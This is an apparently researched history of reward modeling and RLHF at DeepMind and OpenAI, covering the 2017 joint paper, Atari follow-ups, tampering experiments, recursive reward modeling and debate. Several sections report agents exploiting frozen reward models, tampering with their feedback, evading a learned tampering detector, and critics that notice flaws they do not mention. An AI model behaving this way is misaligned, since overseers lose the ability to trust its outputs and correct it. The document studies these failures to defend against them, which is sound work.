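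Experts at either lab could also have helped informally. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind had leading specialists in many subjects whom he could ask questions, and that two well-known professors sat across from his desk. At OpenAI, Schulman could have played a similar role. Such advice rarely appears in a paper, though it can save weeks of work when an algorithm fails for no clear reason.

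Two details weakly suggest that the experiments ran outside DeepMind's internal systems. The researchers used OpenAI Gym for both the robots and the games, and they quoted the price of a machine on Google's public cloud when estimating the cost of the Atari experiments. OpenAI may have hosted the main code, but any two organisations sharing a project would also naturally choose public software and rented computers.

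### How others described the collaboration

Press reports from 2017 confirm that the labs presented the work as joint but add little about who did what. Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), a summary of a Wired article, described both labs as working on the problem but quoted only Amodei. Metz's *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves* (2017), in the New York Times, used OpenAI's boat-race agent to explain how reinforcement learning works. Fortune mentioned the joint algorithm in an article about DeepMind's later safety tests. Each report gave more space to one lab, and which lab depended on the story.

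In *Protecting Against AI’s Existential Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI's work, Sutskever and Amodei (2017) wrote that OpenAI had collaborated with DeepMind. Both were leaders at OpenAI, which Ilya Sutskever had co-founded, and they could easily have left the other lab out.

Amodei and Brown later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, another AI company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Amodei listed the original work on learning from human preferences among the things the founders had done before. He was describing their experience, so DeepMind's absence from the list means little. But because of accounts like this, readers can gradually come to credit a joint result to whichever company its authors now work for.

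### What is established, likely and unknown

The 2017 paper was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Each lab supplied three authors and credited the other at the time, before either could have known how important the method would become. Christiano had described the basic design before the project began, and OpenAI could run the system itself.

Christiano very probably led the work, with Amodei shaping its aims. Leike probably contributed the most of anyone at DeepMind and played a real part in planning and interpreting the experiments. DeepMind probably did more than advise, since Leike is listed second, ahead of Brown, and the paper also lists another DeepMind researcher and a DeepMind founder.

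Nobody has publicly explained who proposed the collaboration, who wrote most of the code or which lab ran which experiments. These gaps matter because the idea was old, and much of the paper's value lay in making it work. For example, either lab could have discovered that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. The project's original code, with a record of who made each change, would probably reveal more than any interview so far. Brown and Martic could also help, since they may well have done much of the implementation.

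## What did DeepMind's own experiments on reward modeling add after 2017?

DeepMind's most lasting result after 2017 was showing clearly that agents can exploit a reward model once people stop correcting it, even if that model has already trained a good agent. Its researchers also found that a few recorded human games greatly help an agent in tasks where it rarely scores by chance. Later experiments extended human feedback to robots, written instructions and simulated 3D worlds, but few of the techniques from that work seem to have reached chatbots.

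### Demonstrations and comparisons on nine Atari games

In November 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues published the direct follow-up to the joint paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They tried to fix two weaknesses of preference comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random may do nothing worth choosing between, so people's choices teach it little. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

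DeepMind's share of the credit is easier to see in this paper than in the 2017 one. Four of the six authors, including the first three, were at DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg), while Irving and Amodei were at OpenAI. The learning algorithm was DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), an extension of DQN that DeepMind's Pietquin and Piot had helped develop.

An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent began by imitating them. Training then continued much as in 2017, except that the recordings stayed in the agent's training data throughout. In some runs the system also made extra comparisons by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the recordings and marking the recorded clips as better.

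The researchers used up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A program gave most of the feedback, but in some runs it came from contractors with no reinforcement learning experience. Six of the nine games came from the 2017 paper, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents have to explore a lot in them before they score.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and a fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, was enough to help significantly. They hurt performance in Enduro because the tester played worse than the agents.

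The appendices by Ibarz and colleagues give these average scores, with a program supplying the comparisons:

| Game | Human tester | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
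| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did better than the true score in Pong and Private Eye, and far worse in Seaquest. The comparison puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because people or programs judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The researchers called their results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, but their human baseline was a single tester, who trailed the computer at Pong by eight points on average.

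Feedback from contractors worked better than feedback from the program only in BeamRider, and it worked clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their comparisons, which did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also taught the agent a goal that differed slightly from the game's. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which don't affect the game's score, and the agent became passive. People's habit of rewarding apparent progress had helped the 2017 agent in Enduro, but human feedback evidently didn't have this advantage in general.

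### Training against a frozen reward model

Normally the agent and the reward model learn together. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though it had a fully trained reward model from the start.

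In Hero, the player flies through a mine to rescue trapped miners. As the new agent trained, its score from the frozen reward model kept rising while its true score in the game plummeted. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and nobody was comparing new clips and marking that behaviour down. The researchers attributed this to learned rewards matching the true ones only roughly over short periods, which an agent can exploit in games where the timing of a reward matters. For example, a reward model might give points for approaching a target as well as for reaching it, so an agent could collect points by approaching it repeatedly.

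The reward model in Hero failed even though it had learned from comparisons made throughout a successful run, whereas the one in the similar Pong failure in 2017 had no examples of good play to learn from. The Hero failure suggests that a reward model is reliable mainly for the agent it trained with, which makes the 2018 result much more worrying than the 2017 one. However, the published training curves show only one run per game, and most of the nine games had no such collapse.

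Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking, a failure researchers now usually call overoptimisation, only when the reward model was frozen. While people or programs kept giving feedback, scores sometimes dropped for a while and then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that continuing feedback was an effective defence in Atari games.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, a student in Montreal, worked as an intern at DeepMind on agents that follow instructions in a small grid world. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model to distinguish examples of finished tasks from situations the agent itself produced. The agent earned a reward when the model classified its result as a finished task. Agents carried out 99.5 percent of instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. When they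 had to arrange blocks into shapes, people judged them successful in 58 percent of episodes. A program generated the examples, so the experiments did not test learning from human feedback.

The researchers then made red squares impossible to move, and the agent's success rate on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98 to 52 percent. Further training against the frozen reward model raised the success rate to 69.3 percent. The result probably differed from Hero's because this reward model was almost always right and only had to recognise a finished arrangement, which left the agent few errors to exploit.

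### Fresh feedback on robots and in 3D worlds

DeepMind's robotics researchers also applied reward modeling to a real robot arm. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people watch a video of the robot and draw a curve showing how close it was to finishing its task. They trained a reward model on these sketches and used it to score the lab's whole archive of robot recordings. The robot learned from the archive without having to practise, which saved time and wear on the robot.

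Each round of training used a fixed reward model, as in the Hero experiment. Early reward models gave high rewards to unwanted behaviour, which the researchers called "delusions". People sketched new curves for the episodes in which this happened, and two or three rounds usually corrected the reward model. The robot then lifted a block in 80 percent of attempts and stacked one block on another in 60 percent. About 900 sketched episodes were enough for lifting and 1,200 for stacking.

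The largest of these experiments took place in a simulated 3D house, where a person gave an agent instructions or asked it questions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found that people struggled to compare two sessions because the rooms, tasks and conversations all differed. Instead, people watched one session and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The researchers treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment, so they could still use the Bradley–Terry model.

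DeepMind's researchers collected 5.1 million marks, far more feedback than in any of the Atari experiments. The agent learned first from recordings of people and then from the reward model. It succeeded in 89 percent of live sessions, which was a little over nine-tenths of the human rate, and it succeeded significantly more often than an agent trained only by imitation. Other agents, trained on rewards that programmers had written for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly on requests from people. This is good evidence for the original argument for learned rewards, in a setting much closer to everyday requests than Atari.

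Abramson and colleagues also tested repeated feedback on one task, building towers. They trained an agent, collected feedback on 66,000 episodes of its behaviour, updated the reward model and trained again. The second agent was better than the first and scored higher than people did. The researchers described reward models as "local", meaning that they are useful only for judging behaviour close to the agent's current behaviour. The experiments on Hero had shown the same thing four years earlier, on a much smaller scale.

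### Finding errors before the agent acts

With continuing feedback, people correct an agent after it has misbehaved, which is too late if it has driven a car off a cliff. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed asking people about behaviour that has not happened. Siddharth Reddy, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Legg and Leike were co-authors.

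Their system, ReQueST, first learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then uses these predictions to invent behaviour for the user to judge. It looks for four kinds:

- behaviour the reward model is unsure about
- behaviour it rates very highly
- behaviour it rates very poorly
- behaviour unlike anything the user has judged before

Showing users the behaviour that the reward model rates highly is especially useful against reward hacking, because they can correct mistakenly high ratings before any agent exploits them.

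In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with the usual methods failed 75 percent of the time. However, the researchers had placed the trap where those methods would almost never come across it during training, so the test is better evidence of what ReQueST can do than of how often it would matter.

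In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the test with real people. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off the edge. The system learned how the environment worked from 160 hours of safe exploration by contractors, who spent another 10 hours sketching rewards for imagined behaviour. Training with this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the contractors' mistakes caused all the falls that did occur with it. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case.

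The ReQueST agent was safer but less effective, eating two of the three apples on average while the standard agent ate all three. Rahtz and colleagues also had to program a bonus for eating, because the sketches rewarded being near an apple and an agent could have scored best by standing next to one. Leike was at OpenAI by then, so this was again a paper from both labs, although the other five authors were at DeepMind.

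### Stopping agents from altering their feedback

An agent might also interfere with the feedback itself, for example by changing the number that records a person's rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues called this tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). All six authors were at DeepMind, but they built on an idea that Christiano had published in 2014, before OpenAI existed. In his "approval-directed" agents, a supervisor rates each action with its long-term effects in mind, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected rating.

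Uesato and colleagues had the agent choose two actions independently at each step. It carries out one of them, and the supervisor rates the other. Suppose that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but that carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating is recorded. A standard agent records 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent picks each action half the time and the two choices are independent. Whichever action the supervisor rates, the agent is tampering in half of the cases, which adds 5 on average:

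- average recorded rating for work = 1 + 5 = 6
- average recorded rating for tampering = 0 + 5 = 5

Work still comes out ahead by 1, as it should. The researchers proved that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to every rating. It can fail if tampering raises some ratings more than others, which they acknowledged many realistic kinds of tampering do.

DeepMind tested the method in a 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the feedback to the agent, so the agent could change its feedback by moving a block.

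| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from far-sighted approval, which was Christiano's part of the design. Rating a separate action removed most of the remaining problem. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector did not recognise. A trained network gave the approval in these experiments, but real supervisors would find it much harder to foresee the long-term effects of every action.

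### What reached language models

OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, September 2019), cited the Atari follow-up and Bahdanau's paper alongside the 2017 paper as earlier uses of reward learning with deep networks. Irving and Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the Atari follow-up, so OpenAI's language team knew DeepMind's results firsthand.

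Language models also needed fresh human feedback during training, at least for harder tasks. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model had learned only from the original model's text. For simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, fresh feedback made no difference. The researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly so that the reward model would still judge its text accurately. They took this penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue, not from DeepMind's Atari experiments.

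Overoptimisation also occurred in language models. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers found that a little training against a fixed reward model produced summaries people judged to be better, but a lot of it made them worse. Continuing feedback is still used in the version of RLHF that Asghari and colleagues described in 2026, which updates its reward model as new comparisons arrive. DeepMind can claim some credit for this lesson, but OpenAI's language team included Christiano and Brown, who knew of the Pong failure from 2017, so the team would probably have watched for the problem anyway.

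The idea of starting with demonstrations is harder to trace. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations before using preference comparisons, the same order as in the Atari follow-up, but this is weak evidence of influence. Ibarz and colleagues noted that the first published version of AlphaGo had also learned from human games before reinforcement learning, and a language model trained on a great deal of human text already imitates human writing.

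Reward sketches, marked moments and invented behaviour appear to have stayed mostly with robots and simulated worlds, where they solved problems that chatbots largely did not have. As Abramson and colleagues pointed out, a language model can easily write two answers to the same question for people to compare. It can also write an unsafe answer for a person to judge without causing a physical accident. But in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Vikrant Varma, tested MONA, a method related to far-sighted approval, on language models to stop them from learning reward hacks that take several steps.

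The agent in the simulated house had improved less at answering questions than at moving objects, so in 2022 Abramson and colleagues suggested borrowing from recent work on dialogue, including DeepMind's own chatbot Sparrow.

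## Was recursive reward modeling a new idea, and was it used?

Recursive reward modeling combined ideas that OpenAI's researchers had mostly published already. Christiano had written about using trained agents to help a person train stronger ones well before DeepMind set out its version in November 2018, though he believed DeepMind's researchers had reached the idea mostly on their own. OpenAI also did more than DeepMind to test the method, and it produced the best-known papers on those tests, all of which Leike co-wrote after he moved there.

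### What the agenda proposed

Leike, Krueger, Tom Everitt, Martic, Vishal Maini and Legg wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* at DeepMind, where Krueger was an intern. They proposed scaling up reward modeling to create agents that do what their users intend.

The researchers hoped that a good enough reward model would solve many safety problems together. If it penalised agents for resisting being switched off, causing irreversible side effects, or cheating when nobody is watching, each problem would not need a separate solution. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they imagined the set of all histories in which an agent behaves as intended, and a reward function that rewards only those. The argument is valid but proves little, because nobody can write out the set. They acknowledged that a real reward model would have to learn it from limited feedback.

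The agenda relies on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as how cats look different from dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The researchers acknowledged that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it. They thought that asking for an explanation would solve this, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. But an explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer, as the grasping robot of 2017 fooled its judges.

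The agenda covered one agent and one user, and left open whose preferences an agent should follow. Wei Dai, a programmer who has long written about AI safety, thought this left out too much. Commenting on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), which announced the paper on the online forum LessWrong, he argued that people judge well only in fairly familiar situations, and that a powerful AI system could quickly make a user's surroundings too unfamiliar. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's scope.

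### How the recursion works

Ordinary reward modeling fails when people can't tell whether a result is good, for instance because they may not understand machine code or be able to foresee what a new gene will do to an ecosystem. In recursive reward modeling, people first train agent 1 on a task they can judge unaided. Agent 1 then helps them judge agent 2, agent 2 helps them judge agent 3, and so on. A helper might summarise a large amount of data, look for relevant facts or solve a small part of the problem.

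One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Another is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. In Leike's slides *Scalable agent alignment* (2019), the helpers check whether that paper is well written and novel, and whether its experiments and proofs are correct. The user then gives an overall verdict.

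Leike explained the method on LessWrong by describing one agent that proposes a plan and another that points out its largest weakness. Suppose a hospital manager needs a plan for moving patient records to a new computer system. She trains the critic first. She sees a plan to move everything in one weekend, along with two objections: staff would have to work overtime, and doctors would have no records if the new system failed. She had not thought of the second objection, but she can easily confirm it, and she picks it as the more serious one. Many choices like this train a reward model, which is then used to train the critic to find serious weaknesses.

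The manager then trains the planner. Without help she would prefer the weekend plan because it is quick. After reading the critic's objections, she prefers to move one department at a time. Another reward model learns from these better-informed choices, and the planner learns from that model. Her verdicts are:

| Plan | Objection: overtime | Objection: no records if the system fails |
|---|---|---|
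| Move everything in one weekend | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Move one department at a time | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The planner's goal is a plan that remains acceptable whatever the critic says. In logical notation:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Here x is a plan, y is an objection, and φ(x, y) is true if the manager accepts the plan after hearing the objection. The symbols ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for every") are called quantifiers. Moving one department at a time satisfies the formula, and the weekend plan does not. If the critic had learned to raise only the overtime objection, both plans would look acceptable and the manager would choose the dangerous one.

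Ordinary reward modeling corresponds to ∃x φ(x), where the agent looks for an x that the person will accept. This resembles NP problems, whose solutions a computer can check quickly even if they are hard to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can be very hard, but checking a proposed trip is easy. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, which fits the assumption that judging is easier than doing. Each level of helpers adds another quantifier, alternating between ∃ and ∀. The researchers found this encouraging because formulas with enough quantifiers can express almost any statement mathematicians care about.

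But the analogy is weak evidence about real tasks. It requires a checker who never makes a mistake, and a hospital manager will make some. Christiano also noted on LessWrong that training does not find the best possible answer at each step.

Mistakes could also build up from one level to the next. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that his team had done little work on this question. He guessed that people could handle many tasks with three to five levels. If 5 percent of judgements were wrong at each of five levels and nothing corrected them, about 77 percent would be right at the top (0.95⁵ = 0.774). Random mistakes may do less damage, because a reward model learns from many judgements and can average them out. A critic that always misses the same weakness is more dangerous, because more judgements would only repeat the mistake.

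People also have to decide what the helpers should check. If they leave something out, the agent may sacrifice it to do better on everything else. Leike expected human experts to choose the checks at first. He thought agents might propose them in the far future.

### The five challenges

The paper listed five challenges for reward modeling:

| Challenge | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to give enough feedback for an accurate reward model |
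| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges situations unlike those in its training data |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits errors in the reward model or interferes with how the system computes rewards |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does serious harm, such as cooking with poisonous ingredients |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but training does not produce an agent that does what it rewards |

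The researchers suggested ten approaches to these challenges, including continuing feedback, learning from existing data and training agents on deliberately difficult cases. They thought the greatest weakness of reward modeling might be errors that an agent could exploit, and gave the example of the agent that had learned to exploit a frozen reward model in Hero. DeepMind's later experiments with imagined behaviour and tampering addressed other challenges. The challenges were not all new, and the researchers acknowledged that *Concrete Problems* had already discussed reward hacking, safe exploration and unfamiliar situations in 2016.

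### What Christiano and Irving had already published

Christiano had suggested recursive training in his early writing on approval-directed agents. As Rohin Shah summarised the idea in the Alignment Newsletter in November 2018, a person can consult an agent while deciding how to rate its actions. If the agent's help makes the person a better judge, the person can train a better agent, which can then give better help.

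In March 2017, three months before the joint paper with DeepMind, Christiano described a version that used reward learning. A person's judgements train a reward function, which trains an agent that is less capable than the person but much faster. The person might then spend an hour on each judgement and consult the agent thousands of times. These assisted judgements train a more capable agent, and the cycle repeats. This is very close to DeepMind's proposal, although Christiano's agents would help with the person's thinking in general, while DeepMind's would handle specific parts of an evaluation.

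Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) then proposed debate. In *AI safety via debate*, they suggested training two agents to argue for different answers while a person decides who gave the most true and useful information. The person has to judge the agents' points but doesn't have to think of them. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, one agent recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

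The debate experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier received only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

Irving and colleagues also described training a system to give answers and point out flaws in them, then flaws in those criticisms, and so on. They matched each step to another logical quantifier, and DeepMind's researchers credited them with this analogy. Leike's example of a plan and its weakness is therefore very similar to a debate with two turns. Irving and colleagues also suggested training reward models to judge most of the debates, to save human time.

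Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a month before DeepMind's paper appeared. In this method, a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. As the model improves, its copies help the person produce better answers for the next round of training.

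The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the questions, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* said the idea was in its very early stages.

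Christiano and colleagues trained the model by imitation, but they suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the person and the helpers and training the model to maximise it. DeepMind's agenda was largely about this variation.

| | Debate | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | OpenAI, May 2018 | OpenAI, October 2018 | DeepMind, November 2018 |
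| What the helpers do | Argue for an answer and attack the other side's | Answer smaller questions | Judge or explain parts of a result |
| What the person does | Picks the winner | Splits questions and combines answers | Judges the whole result |
| How the main agent learns | By trying to win | By imitating the combined answer | By maximising a learned reward |
| First test | Handwritten digits | Five toy problems | None in the paper |

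### The question of priority

When the agenda came out, Wei Dai asked on LessWrong whether it was a subset of Christiano's, since Christiano had already described recursive scaling and reward modeling as one possible version of his approach. If so, Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more attention, but disappointed that DeepMind probably didn't have a more promising approach of its own.

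Leike replied that he was "not entirely sure". He and his co-authors had thought, while developing recursive reward modeling, that amplification was quite different and meant training a model to imitate the steps of an expert's reasoning. They had settled on that description after consulting Christiano and the researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller. By the time of the discussion, Leike understood amplification so broadly that he counted debate and even AlphaGo as examples and could not say what would fall outside it. He asked Christiano to answer.

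Christiano said recursive reward modeling fitted his amplification framework, "though my understanding is that it was arrived at mostly independently". He had intended amplification mainly as a tool for analysing training methods, not as a way to claim credit for every method of that form. He hoped he had not made it much harder for others to get due credit for ideas that fitted the framework.

This is good evidence of independence, because Christiano had the most to gain from claiming the idea. But he was giving a secondhand understanding of how DeepMind's researchers had worked. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier post had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively, and asked whether DeepMind's researchers had read it, but nobody in the discussion answered him.

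The researchers were also in close contact. Leike had already written papers with Christiano, Irving and Amodei. The agenda thanks all three OpenAI researchers for detailed feedback, cites their papers on debate and amplification, and describes recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification. Leike and his co-authors may have thought of the recursion themselves, but they developed and published it with plenty of help from people who had worked on similar ideas for longer.

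The proposals did differ. Leike explained on LessWrong that in recursive reward modeling people split up the evaluation of a task, not the task itself. Shah made a similar distinction but saw it as a drawback. He called recursive reward modeling "less recursive" because judging part of a novel is a different kind of task from writing one, whereas amplification uses the same kind of question at every level. He also doubted that DeepMind's method would work for slow tasks such as teaching children mathematics, which might take months to produce a result to judge.

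DeepMind's researchers also focused more on agents that act in the world. In 2019 Leike said that, by contrast, work at OpenAI and Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break down reasoning, centred on answering questions and training language models. He thought people would want agents that could browse websites and send emails, and that safety methods had to work for these agents too.

The most original part of the agenda was probably how it combined these ideas. The agenda itself makes a similarly modest claim, that it combines existing work into "one coherent narrative" and adds much more detail about the challenges and possible solutions. Other researchers accepted recursive reward modeling as a distinct proposal. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) lists it beside amplification and debate as a major contender. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact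 of RLHF research* also names it separately, calling debate and recursive reward modeling plausible ways to align mildly superhuman systems. DeepMind therefore deserves most of the credit for this version and its name, but not for the broader idea of using AI to help people train better AI.

### OpenAI's tests on books and code

In December 2019, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". A good test needed a task that people could not judge unaided but that existing agents could perform, and few tasks met both conditions. He considered chess, with a helper that coloured the squares under attack so that a beginner could recognise checkmate. But computers could already play chess, so this test would have taught researchers little that they couldn't learn from simpler experiments.

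Language models soon provided better tasks. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short sections, then combined and summarised those summaries until it had one for the whole book. People could judge the later summaries against the earlier ones without reading the novel. People who had read the books gave the model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the average for human summaries, only 5 percent of the time, and 5 out of 7 about 15 percent of the time.

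Leike and Christiano both co-authored the paper, which related its method to both of their proposals. The method used human demonstrations, preference comparisons and reward models. But the model did the same kind of work at every level, so by Shah's distinction the experiment is closer to amplification than to DeepMind's fantasy novel example.

OpenAI's work on criticism was closer to Leike's example of a plan and its weakness. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People found about 50 percent more flaws with the models' criticism, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. However, the models learned by imitating human criticism, not from a reward model. The researchers also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not mention, which is a problem for any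 method that relies on a critic to find the most serious flaw.

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was the closest of the three to the first step of DeepMind's proposal. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted errors into code written by ChatGPT and described them, and other contractors compared criticisms of the code. The researchers then trained the critic with RLHF. For errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred the model's criticism to a human's 63 percent of the time. The critic sometimes reported errors that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone and found about as many real errors.

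The critic was an agent trained by reward modeling to help people judge another system's work, as DeepMind had proposed. OpenAI said it was starting to use similar models to help collect human feedback. However, the published experiments tested how well people found errors with the critic's help, not whether training a model on their judgements improved it. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind appears to have published a test of the full method, with several levels of helpers, on a realistic task.

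Leike co-authored all three OpenAI papers and brought the agenda's ideas with him, but OpenAI supplied the language models, the contractors and most of the researchers, and already had its own work on debate and amplification. The tests are good evidence that the idea was useful, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have thought of it without DeepMind.

### Debate and amplified oversight at DeepMind

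DeepMind's later research on AI-assisted judging drew heavily on debate, which Irving had helped invent at OpenAI before he moved. In the original theory, an honest debater defending a true answer might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), written at Google DeepMind, sets out rules under which an honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, an exponential count such as 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion steps, while a polynomial count such as 50² is 2,500. The rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. These results assume ideal debaters and judges, so they don't show how well people would do.

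Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker language models in place of human judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser that might have been assigned to argue for the wrong answer. They were also more accurate with debate than without help when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

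Google DeepMind now calls the broader aim amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge a system's output as well as they would if they understood all the system's reasons for producing it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this on fact-checking. An AI assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This supports DeepMind's original suggestion that helpers should provide information for a person to judge.

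Irving later moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, where work on debate continued. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues outlined how a developer might argue that an AI research agent trained through debate was safe to use. The argument is limited to settings that can tolerate some mistakes, so it does not assume perfect judging.

Researchers were still working on debate in 2026. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues extended the theory in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with Australia's AI safety institute, cited DeepMind's 2018 agenda and the early papers on debate and amplification. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used a language model to write arguments in different styles while keeping their evidence, conclusions and certainty the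 same, so if the style changed who won, the judge was responding to something other than the evidence.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The assumption that judging is easier than doing became especially important in Leike's later plans. In July 2023 he told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that ordinary RLHF would not scale, because it relies on people understanding in detail what a system is doing. He named recursive reward modeling among the methods that use AI to help people judge difficult work. OpenAI then planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and people would have needed to know whether its research was good. Leike had acknowledged elsewhere that there would be serious trouble if judging alignment proposals were no easier than writing them.

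Some of what he told Filan counts against the assumption for this kind of work. He said alignment was still a vague and confusing problem, and that experts disagreed a lot about which directions were most promising. If so, their judgements would be an unreliable signal for training a reward model. A helper can check an experiment's code, but that doesn't show whether the experiment was worth doing.

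Leike hoped to avoid the hardest judgements by giving the system small tasks, such as suggesting an experiment to follow up a paper. A person would only have to say whether the suggestion looked better than their own ideas, without waiting to see how the research turned out. This makes judging quicker but not necessarily more accurate, because a suggestion can look good and still produce nothing useful.

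In 2019 he had told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modeling was probably not well suited to moral philosophy. People could judge whether a book on the subject was novel and interesting, but he didn't know how they could tell whether it had changed their values for the better. He saw no way to build a training signal for the harder questions without simpler judgements that people could base on firm evidence.

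## How did human feedback reach language models, and what was DeepMind's part?

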